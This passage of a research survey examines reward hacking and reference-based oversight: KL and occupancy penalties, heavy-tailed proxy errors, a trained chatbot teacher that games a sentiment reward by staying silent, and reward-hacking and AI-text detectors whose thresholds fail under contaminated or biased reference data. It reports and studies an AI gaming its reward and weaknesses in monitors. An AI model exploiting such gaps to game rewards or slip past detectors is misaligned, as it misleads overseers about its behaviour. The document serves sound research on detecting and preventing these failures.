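$$G \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r},$$

where $\chi^2$ is short for the divergence above. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 0.25 and the proxy gain is 0.4. The square root comes to 0.3, so the true reward must have risen by at least $(0.4-0.3)/0.8 = 0.125$ standard deviations. If the correlation were only 0.4, the same calculation would give about −0.15, and the true reward might have fallen.

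The proof rescales the proxy $\tilde Z$ and the true reward $Z$ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. It then splits $\tilde Z$ into $rZ$, which is proportional to the true reward, and a remainder, $\tilde Z - rZ$, which has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, switching from the reference to the new policy changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The remainder therefore contributes at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy gain. The rest comes from $rZ$, and dividing it by $r$ gives the gain in true reward.

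A developer can use the bound as a training objective by maximising the proxy reward minus $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of the divergence. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. But setting the penalty this way requires an estimate of $r$, so someone has to measure the true reward on at least a sample of the reference's behaviour.

Every part of the guarantee is relative to the reference, as is Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. A car that tailgates slightly less than the drivers it copied can meet the guarantee and not count as reward hacking, yet still be dangerous. The correlation is relative too, so if nobody crashed during the recordings, average speed may look like an excellent proxy because the cases where it fails are missing. And if none of the drivers ever left a two-second gap in heavy traffic, a car that does so has infinite divergence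 from the reference, and the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

It follows from the theorem that if the reference falls short of the best possible policy by $\epsilon$ standard deviations, the new policy falls short by at most $\epsilon$ minus the guaranteed gain. But the guaranteed gain may be zero. For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a task in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards but the bound on the gain never rises above zero. The theorem can still be used to avoid a loss there, but not to show that a policy improves on the reference.

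### Why single actions are not enough

The theorem uses occupancy measures because a penalty on action probabilities cannot provide the same guarantee. For almost any such penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a task in which a policy improves the penalized objective while lowering the true reward.

In their construction, a system in a good situation can slip into a bad one and never get out. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference slips with probability 0.01 per step and the new policy with probability 0.02. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions in the good situation is only about 0.004. Yet the good situation's share of the discounted time spent in the two situations falls from 50% to 33%. The proxy scores the bad situation higher, so training encourages the change. The proxy still correlates with the true reward overall, because the two agree in other situations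 that the policies visit equally often.

When a chatbot answers one prompt and stops, its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the two kinds of divergence are equal if the whole answer counts as a single action. They can differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because each action then changes the model's next input.

Occupancy is harder to measure than action probabilities because no formula gives it directly from the two policies. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the reference's. They use its output to estimate the divergence and lower the reward wherever the new policy goes much more often than the reference did.

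### How much of the possible gain remained

They tested these penalties in five tasks, with references that were mostly clones of formulas, controllers and other models. In the tomato task, a toy problem, a robot should water plants but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For each kind of penalty, it shows the best result across both divergences and all the strengths they tried.

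| Task | Reference | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same | – |

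Without a penalty for departing from the reference, every policy performed far worse than its reference. Penalizing differences in actions prevented most of the damage but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Penalizing differences in occupancy did better in all four tasks where the two penalties differ.

In the table, the best penalty for traffic gained 1.13 over the reference, which is 84% of the 1.35 gained by training on the true reward. The share was 86% for glucose but only 21% for the pandemic.

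These figures are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer normally can't do. The medians can also hide failures. One version of the occupancy penalty had a median of −1.34 in traffic but a standard deviation of 22.6 across the five runs, so at least one run must have gone very badly.

The pandemic result is what one would expect if the reference limits how well the penalized policy can do. If the best lockdown policy is very different from anything in the reference, a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking will also keep the system away from that policy. But the three tasks also differ in their proxies, simulators and difficulty, so the low figure could have another cause. The traffic reference was also poor, yet the penalized policy still achieved most of the possible improvement. In the tomato task, the penalized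 policy did better than the one trained on the true reward, perhaps because staying near a sensible reference made good behaviour easier to find. A proper test would vary the quality of the reference while keeping the task and proxy fixed.

### Doing without a good reference

Opryshko and colleagues came closer to such a test when they checked fixed policies in four grid worlds and often found no penalty strength that favoured the right one. Their own method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, needs no safe reference policy. It works by controlling which experiences a system learns from:

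1. Train the system on some experiences that contain no hacking, so that it learns to estimate how good a policy is.
2. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, train one copy of the system with that experience and another without it.
3. Score the behaviour of both copies using the system's current estimates.
4. Discard the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. The check in steps 2 to 4 may not fully explain this result. A simpler version learned a reward model from the initial experiences, froze it and skipped the check, and it did equally well in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen model contained errors.

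The initial experiences are still a kind of reference, but they don't have to show competent behaviour. Random movements were enough for the robots because they rarely trigger the hack. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected the experiences in versions of the games with the hack removed, which is possible only if someone already knows about the hack. The method also cannot help if the system has learned to value the wrong thing from the start. For example, a racing boat that already values collecting boosts will accept experiences that teach it to circle for boosts forever. Drivers' recordings could cause the same problem if they taught the system to value tailgating.

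In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, a judge compares runs of the trained policy with runs of the reference. This method requires even less of the reference. It outperformed training with Laidlaw and colleagues' best occupancy penalties, but the comparison is uneven because only Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method received new judgements. It also matched or beat the rival methods when the reference was a randomly initialised network.

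Under strong assumptions, including a judge who never errs, the trained policy is provably at least as good as the reference once it stops changing. Because this guarantee is relative to the reference, it ensures very little when the reference acts at random, so the good results in that case must come from the simulated judge. The repaired reward could also still be exploited. In the glucose task, training on it for longer eventually made the policy worse.

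### Rare actions and heavy tails

Developers who keep a penalty usually choose KL, which penalizes rare actions lightly. KL averages the logarithm of how many times as likely each action has become, while chi-squared averages that number itself. Each time a system takes an action it has made 1,000 times as likely, the action counts as about 6.9 in the KL average and about 1,000 in the chi-squared average.

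*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a tiny KL divergence from the reference without being any more useful than the reference. This happens when the proxy's errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare.

Suppose one in a trillion of the reference policy's answers mistakenly gets a score of a million. A policy that gives such an answer one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 1,000. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.02, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a score of a million would be so improbable that the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 500 million.

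Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so their warning applies to future sources of reward rather than to the models they tested.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

So far the reference has been the policy that people trust. In practice it is often an imitator of that policy, and *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system that stays close to an imitator may not stay close to the people the imitator copies.

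KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C. Suppose the drivers never mount the pavement, but an imitator does so with probability 0.001. The KL divergence from the drivers to the imitator is only 0.001, so the imitator matches them closely by this measure. If a car behaves exactly like the imitator, the divergence from the car to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the car to the drivers is infinite. Training an imitator normally makes only the divergence from the drivers to the imitator small.

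Cohen and colleagues' main theorem makes the problem worse. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might be generating the demonstrator's actions. The imitator starts by giving a program that is $\ell$ bits long a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so it favours short programs, and then updates the weights as it sees more actions. Now take an event $E$ that has never happened before. The argument goes as follows:

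1. For every program that predicts the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$. This covers a description of the reward, a description of $E$, a number that says how much reward to aim for, and some code for finding a policy that achieves it.
3. The second program therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
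4. Because $E$ has never happened, the two programs have always made the same predictions, and no amount of data has changed the ratio between their weights.
5. After $E$, at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight predicts reward-seeking behaviour. A system can adopt this behaviour for a KL cost of about $\Delta$ bits.

The divergence from the reference that this requires doesn't depend on how long the system continues afterwards, or on how good the demonstrators were. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this is extraordinarily slow. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

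No real model is an ideal imitator, and $\Delta$ may be large in practice. But $\Delta$ is added only once, whereas the total allowed by a per-step budget grows with the length of the task. A budget of 0.1 per token would add up to 1,000 over 10,000 tokens.

Replacing KL with *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same set of outcomes, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on this distance, the best policy makes an action more likely than the reference does only if that action maximises the proxy reward. This would happen even if the reference copied the demonstrators perfectly. With KL, an outcome that is impossible under the reference at least stays impossible.

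### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model by training a system to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral served as the reference and also played the student. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive another model judged the reply to be. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

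They had trouble with the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a stronger penalty stopped it from learning anything. They instead gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for the whole episode. The larger budget averages less than 0.08 nats per token.

The teacher learned to say nothing. The student usually responds to silence with silence, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Short exchanges also leave room for more rewards. Most of the teacher's divergence from Mixtral came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. The 10-nat limit was too tight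 for that switch, but the teacher was still silent much of the time.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and judged the trained teacher better than plain Mixtral in only 15.3% of comparisons with the 10-nat budget and 11.3% with the 20-nat budget. Lengthening the episodes without changing the total budget left empty messages about equally frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

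A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a pattern nearly certain if the reference would produce it about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that 22,000 real conversations would include even one in which a teacher repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's, as the theory predicts, but they are guessing about the training data rather than measuring it.

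The evidence is modest in other ways too. There were three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward. The experiment also didn't test whether strategies that earn nearly the highest reward tend to be simple. Silence is simple, but it only happened to earn a high reward here. The experiment does show that a small budget can allow a lasting change if the reference is likely to continue the new pattern.

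### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. Suppose one model predicts that a driver at a junction will merge with probability 0.7 and wait with probability 0.3, while another assigns 0.5 to each. The pessimistic imitator merges with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

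If the set includes the correct model, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A system's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second, even though KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. If the drivers never mount the pavement, the imitator gives that action a probability of zero, and any finite limit on KL divergence rules it out. With suitable settings, the probability that the correct model always stays in the set can be as close to 1 as the developer likes.

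The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic task. A handful of trained networks could stand in for the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe could happen, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. The researchers also accept that a system limited in this way may be less capable than an unrestricted one.

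Someone also has to be available to help. Requests become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but there can still be many of them. For example, a request probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ meets this condition, and the system would still ask for help about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

The remedy also protects only against things the demonstrators never do. Cohen and colleagues require the demonstrators only to avoid the outcomes that worry the designers. Drivers who never mount the pavement meet that requirement for pavements. But if they tailgate every day, even a perfect pessimistic imitator will learn to tailgate, and a system that copies the imitator can tailgate without using any of its budget.

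## How faults in the reference reach the detector

A car that tailgates exactly as often as the drivers it copied scores zero on a detector that compares it with those drivers. Building a detector involves more than choosing whom to compare with, though, and a fault can get in by four routes:

- *The examples taken as normal.* Developers assume that a set of recordings or texts is free of the fault, and part of it isn't.
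- *The labels.* People mark examples as acceptable or unacceptable, and their mistakes lean in one direction. The wording of the question can be enough to cause this, as Balagopalan and colleagues found.
- *The features.* The detector measures something that accompanies the fault but also accompanies harmless behaviour.
- *The threshold.* Someone sets the alarm level from the reference data, or from a guess about how much of the data is bad.

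The route a fault took matters because a fix for one route often doesn't work for another. New labels, for example, won't help a detector that measures the wrong thing.

### The same fault against different references

Suppose a car cuts in dangerously at 30% of its lane changes. With only two options, to commit the fault or not, the KL divergence from a reference that cuts in 0.1% of the time is

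$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.001}+0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.999}\approx 1.71-0.25=1.46 \text{ nats}.$$

The table shows the same calculation for other references. In the last row, the reference has a different fault, tailgating, and the monitored car never tailgates.

| Monitored car | Reference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts in 30% of the time | Cuts in 0.1% of the time | 1.46 |
| Cuts in 30% of the time | Cuts in 3% of the time | 0.46 |
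| Cuts in 30% of the time | Cuts in 30% of the time | 0 |
| Never tailgates | Tailgates 60% of the time | 0.92 |

The car is equally dangerous in the first three rows. If the reference cuts in 3% of the time and tailgates 60% of the time, the dangerous car scores 0.46 for cutting in, while a car that differs from the reference only by never tailgating scores 0.92. Any threshold low enough to flag the first car also flags the second. Switching to the Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't help, because the second car still scores higher (0.27, compared with 0.08 for the first).

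It doesn't take many bad drivers to produce the second row. If one driver in ten cuts in 30% of the time and the others never do, a clone of the whole group cuts in 3% of the time. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, write the general case as

$$P_{\text{data}} = \epsilon\,P_{\text{bad}} + (1-\epsilon)\,P_{\text{good}},$$

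where $\epsilon$ is the share of bad examples. This puts a ceiling on the detector's score. If the monitored system behaves exactly like the bad examples, the reference gives each of its actions at least $\epsilon$ times the probability that the system does, so the KL divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/\epsilon)$. That is 2.3 if a tenth of the examples are bad. For an ideal imitator like the one Cohen and colleagues describe, the same ceiling applies to the whole run, however long it is.

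### Thresholds that come from the reference

A common way to choose a threshold is to score the reference data and take a percentile of the scores. A threshold at the 90th percentile flags a tenth of the reference data, no matter how much of it is bad. Another way is to tell the software what share of the data to treat as anomalous, which usually also sets the threshold at a percentile.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six detectors for different kinds of reward hacking and applied them to 15,247 training episodes from games, simulated robots and other tasks. One detector looks for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the reward signal itself. It summarises each episode's rewards in ten statistics and passes them to an isolation forest, a method that splits the data at random and treats a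 point as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. They assumed that 10% of the data was anomalous and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training scores.

Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and judged 21.3% of them to be hacked. If the training data had the same share and the detector were meant to find every hack, a threshold that flags a tenth of the episodes would miss more than half of the hacks, even with a perfect ranking. But that threshold would flag far too many episodes if the detector were meant to find only tampering. Three other categories accounted for 89.7% of the hacks, which leaves at most 2.2% of episodes for tampering, so at most 22% of the alarms could be right. Shihab and colleagues report a precision of 72.1% for this detector, which is hard to reconcile with that threshold unless the test episodes looked much less unusual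 than the training ones. They also tried assumed shares from 5% to 15% and found that F1 scores changed by only about 0.04. This is mildly reassuring, although both 2% and 21% fall outside the range they tested.

Another of their detectors scores how surprising an episode's actions are and flags the episode if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average for normal episodes. Bad episodes among the "normal" ones raise both the average and the standard deviation. Suppose clean episodes have an average score of 0, hacked ones have an average of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With clean data the threshold is 2, so the detector flags a typical hack. If 21.3% of the data are hacks, the average rises to 0.85 and the standard deviation to 1.92. The threshold is then 4.7, so the detector misses a typical hack.

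It isn't clear whether the normal episodes were all free of hacking. The paper describes training one of the comparison methods on "the 2,156 expert-annotated non-hacking episodes", but 2,156 is the size of the whole annotated set. Either the number is a mistake or about 459 hacked episodes were used as examples of normal behaviour. Another part of the same work took a safer approach and learned the expected correlation between proxy and true reward from early in training, since most hacks appeared later.

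### Research on contaminated data

Statisticians call reference data with unnoticed bad examples *contaminated*. According to Patra and Ben Taieb, experiments usually cover contamination of 0% to 20%. They also cite a survey of 57 datasets in which the median share of anomalies was 5%. When most drivers have the same bad habit, the share of bad examples is well above 20%.

Even a small share of anomalies in the training data can make a detector worse. *IMPACT* (2026) added anomalies to the training data of several detectors, at shares between 2% and 10%. Most of the detectors got steadily worse because they learned to pass new anomalies that resembled the added ones.

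Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out the effect on thresholds. Their detector gives each new case a p-value, which is roughly the share of reference cases that look at least as unusual, and raises an alarm if this is no more than a chosen level $\alpha$. With clean reference data, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of normal cases cause false alarms. If the reference data contain $n_0$ normal cases and $n_1$ outliers, the false-alarm rate is at most

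$$\alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,\big(1-\alpha-F\big),$$

where $F$ is the expected share of those outliers that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference cases are outliers that score higher than all the normal cases, and $\alpha$ is 2%. A new case causes an alarm only if it outscores all but 19 of the reference cases, so the threshold lies among the outliers and $F$ is 0.62. The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% or less, but the detector catches only about 39% of new outliers of the same kind. In tests on nine datasets, contamination consistently made the detector too conservative in this way.

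The formula also covers the opposite case, in which the detector scores the bad examples as ordinary. Suppose half of the 1,000 reference drivers tailgate, and the detector learned from similar drivers, so it scores every tailgater lower than every careful driver. $F$ is then 1, and the limit on false alarms doubles to 4%. The detector flags careful drivers twice as often as its operator intended and doesn't flag the tailgaters.

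Deleting the most suspicious reference cases can raise the false-alarm rate. If a developer deletes the top 50 of the 1,000 cases and only ten are outliers, the other 40 are the most unusual normal cases. Without them the threshold drops, and the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to about 6%. Bashari and colleagues have a person check the top 50 or so and delete only the confirmed outliers. In their experiments, this caught more outliers while keeping false alarms under control.

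Most other remedies also start by looking for unusual examples. *RoCA* (2025) lists three families of them: allowing some training examples to fall outside the boundary of "normal", dropping suspicious examples and retraining, and using suspicious examples to teach the detector what to flag. Many of these methods need to know the share of bad examples, which developers rarely know. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by tracking how well a neural network reconstructs each example early in its training and removing examples whose pattern few others share. These methods all help with rare faults but, like the outlier filters for demonstrations, fail when most demonstrators share the fault. A person who checks only the highest scores would also miss a shared fault.

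Patra and Ben Taieb's own method brings in evidence from outside the training data. If $f(x)$ is the probability that the contaminated detector gives to a case $x$, and $T(x)$ is a score that is higher for cases the evidence supports as normal, the corrected probability is proportional to

$$f(x)\,\exp\!\big(T(x)/\beta\big).$$

This correction has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the evidence in place of the reward. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight. They prove that the correction brings the detector closer to the true distribution of normal cases exactly when the average of $T(x)/\beta$ over those cases exceeds the logarithm of the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. That is, the evidence has to favour normal cases over the other cases the detector accepts. The evidence can come from another model, but models share many errors, so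 crash records would be a better source for judging driving.

### Labels: dialect and toxic language

Software that detects toxic language is a well-documented case of the label route. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which paid workers had labelled with categories such as "offensive" and "abusive". They used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans. This probability correlated with the "offensive" label in the first dataset at 0.42 and with the "abusive" label in the second at 0.35.

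They then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets it had not seen. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English the researchers associated with White users. The second wrongly labelled tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% and 4.5% for the same two groups. On a separate collection of tweets from people who had reported their own race, those by African Americans were about 1.5 times as likely to be classed as offensive.

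Overall accuracy did not reveal this, since a test that uses the same labels as the training data can't show that those labels are wrong. The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on the others (87.5%), probably because most AAE tweets in that dataset were labeled "offensive" and the test counted agreement with the label as correct.

Sap and colleagues tested how much the labels depended on what the workers knew by collecting new ones for 1,351 tweets, five per tweet in each condition. With no extra information, workers said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when workers were told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Nobody knows the correct percentage, so the experiment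 shows that the labels depend on context but not which set is right. The choice of examples probably contributed to the bias too, because the first dataset came from searches for terms in a hate-speech database. Such searches also pick up slurs that a community has reclaimed and uses affectionately.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) later confirmed the finding in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as toxic, while the raters' race made no difference. Changing the racial mix of raters may therefore achieve little by itself.

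*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) kept the labels unchanged and used adversarial training, in which one part of the system learns to recover a text's dialect from the classifier's internal signals and the classifier learns to prevent this. False positives on African American English (AAE) fell substantially, with little loss of accuracy on hate speech.

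Raising the threshold for everyone would also reduce false positives, but it would let through more abuse aimed at the same speakers. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) make this point in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* and show that the underlying problem persists. They tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless messages that look alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the harmful message from the harmless one.

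### Features: non-native writers and AI text

In detectors of AI-written text, the reference works the other way round. A language model represents how a machine would write, and closeness to it raises the alarm. Many of these detectors measure *perplexity*, which for a text of $N$ words is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(w_i\,|\,w_{<i})\Big),$$

where $q$ is the probability the model gives to each word after the ones before it. If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Predictable text has low perplexity, and people writing in a second language tend to choose more predictable words.

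*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

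The groups also differed in age and topic, so tests that changed the essays' wording give more convincing evidence. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the American essays, the share rose to 56.7%. The detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after an AI had rewritten parts of them, so they were evidently responding to word choice and not to who wrote the text.

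Liang and colleagues warned that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an old model. Companies soon reported better results. Turnitin, whose detector was not in the study, pointed out that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words. It tested its own detector on up to 2,000 texts per group and found no significant difference between native and non-native writers for texts of at least 300 words, but a larger gap for shorter ones. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reports no false positives on the same 91 essays and a false positive rate of 0.09% on 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates. Pangram attributes the first result to the make-up of its training data. Both companies were defending their products, but Pangram's explanation is plausible, because a detector trained on plenty of learners' writing can learn that simple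 English is often human.

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) argues that people overreacted to the 2023 study. Hao, who works for the testing organisation ETS, cites larger studies that Hao co-authored, which show that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. This is a fair reply to the claim that all detectors are biased, but it doesn't show that detectors people can download and use without adjustment are unbiased.

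Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 AI-text detectors on manuscripts by non-native writers and on professionally edited versions of them. On documents from 2018 to 2022, before AI writing was common, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The four detectors that use simple word statistics flagged nearly everything, while Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from different language models, flagged almost nothing. Editing raised one detector's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%, so making the English more native does not reliably reduce false positives. The study included no native writers, so it can't measure bias between native and non-native writers. The extreme rates are also partly due to the threshold, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 for all of them.

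One of the 13 detectors, which OpenAI released in 2019, flagged 93.1% of the unedited manuscripts. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's detector from that release on about 60,000 Reddit posts, also with a threshold of 0.5, and it flagged only 1.7%. A threshold that suits casual posts can evidently be useless for academic prose. Even at that low rate, the detector wrongly flagged posts from forums for autistic people more often (1.9%) than posts from general forums (1.5%). The gap remained when the researchers controlled for perplexity, so some other feature must be partly responsible.

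Users can also undo a detector's good calibration by changing what counts as an alarm. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as alarms and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

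## Testing a reference before relying on it

The researchers could measure GPTZero's false alarms because they had essays from before ChatGPT existed, which they knew people had written. A developer who wants to rely on a reference policy needs the same kind of outside evidence. The following procedure applies to any field where the reference and the monitored system can respond to the same cases.

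1. Save the reference and fix the rules of the test before seeing any results.
2. Run the reference and the system on representative cases, and adjudicate their disagreements.
3. Adjudicate a random sample of their agreements.
4. Calculate what fault rate the number of cases can rule out, and search separately for rare, severe faults.
5. Plant known faults and count how many the reviewers and the detector find.
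6. Replace the reference with another and see which alarms change.
7. Identify situations missing from the reference's data, and decide what the detector should do in them.

Step 1 guards against choosing rules that happen to suit the data. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied software that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers with low confidence scores. On one set of questions, answers based on an empty query result were right only 6.5% of the time, so a check for empty results looked useful. They wrote down the check and its pass criterion before generating any answers to a second set. On that set, answers based on an empty result were right 73.0% of the time, and the check failed.

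### Adjudicating disagreements

For each disagreement, the adjudicator should see the situation and the two actions in random order, without knowing which action came from the reference. Medical trials suggest that hiding the source matters more for subjective questions, such as whether a lane change was dangerous, than for objective ones, such as whether two cars touched. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that when assessors of subjective yes-or-no outcomes knew who had received the treatment, odds ratios were 36% lower, which made treatments look better. It found no such difference when it pooled subjective and objective outcomes. Another review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found a bias in the same direction but rated most of the evidence as low certainty.

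Suppose the system and the reference each decide whether a gap in traffic is big enough to merge into. The system is wrong 1% of the time, the reference is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of

$$0.01\times 0.95 + 0.05\times 0.99 = 0.0095 + 0.0495 = 0.059.$$

In 10,000 decisions, the system and the reference disagree on 590. The reference is wrong in 495 of these, or 84%, and the system is wrong in the other 95. An overseer who blamed the system for every disagreement would estimate its error rate at 5.9%, when it is actually 1%. In another five decisions, or 0.05%, both are wrong and agree with each other, so the detector doesn't flag the error.

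It is tempting to skip the adjudication and correct for the reference's errors by calculation. If $d$ is the rate of disagreement and $r$ the reference's error rate, then under independence the system's error rate is

$$s = \frac{d-r}{1-2r}.$$

With $d = 5.9\%$ and $r = 5\%$, this gives the right answer, 1%. But if the developer believes $r$ is 4%, the formula gives 2.1%, so a mistake of one percentage point in $r$ roughly doubles the estimate. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads head scans, sensibly recalculated the software's accuracy under a range of assumed error rates for the radiologists. A range like this shows how much the result depends on $r$, but the calculation still assumes that the errors are unrelated.

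Adjudicators also need to be able to answer "unclear", and the analyst should not drop those cases. Suppose they settle 530 of the 590 disagreements, finding the reference wrong in 445 and the system wrong in 85. If the analyst drops the other 60, the reference accounts for 84% of the errors. Counting all 60 as system errors lowers that share to 75%, and counting them all as reference errors raises it to 86%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting only the 84%. When a policy has more than two possible actions, adjudicators should also be able to answer "both acceptable" and "neither acceptable".

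### Why agreements need checking too

The number of hidden errors rises well above five if the system and the reference tend to fail on the same cases. With the error rates still at 1% and 5%, the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for pairs of models gives these figures for 10,000 decisions.

| Correlation between errors | Disagreements | Only reference wrong | Only system wrong | Both wrong |
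|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 590 | 495 | 95 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 546 | 473 | 73 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 504 | 452 | 52 | 48 |
| 0.44 (the maximum) | 400 | 400 | 0 | 100 |

The system makes 100 errors in every row. Disagreements reveal 95 of them when the errors are independent, about half when the correlation is 0.2, and none in the last row. Judged by disagreements, the system therefore looks better as the correlation rises, although it hasn't improved.

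Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 patients. The tests disagreed on nine patients, and the new test was right about eight of them. They agreed on the other 211, but both were wrong about seven, which made up most of the new test's eight errors. If an analyst corrects the nine disagreements and assumes that every agreement is right, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 sick patients (98%), when it actually detected 44 of 51 (86%).

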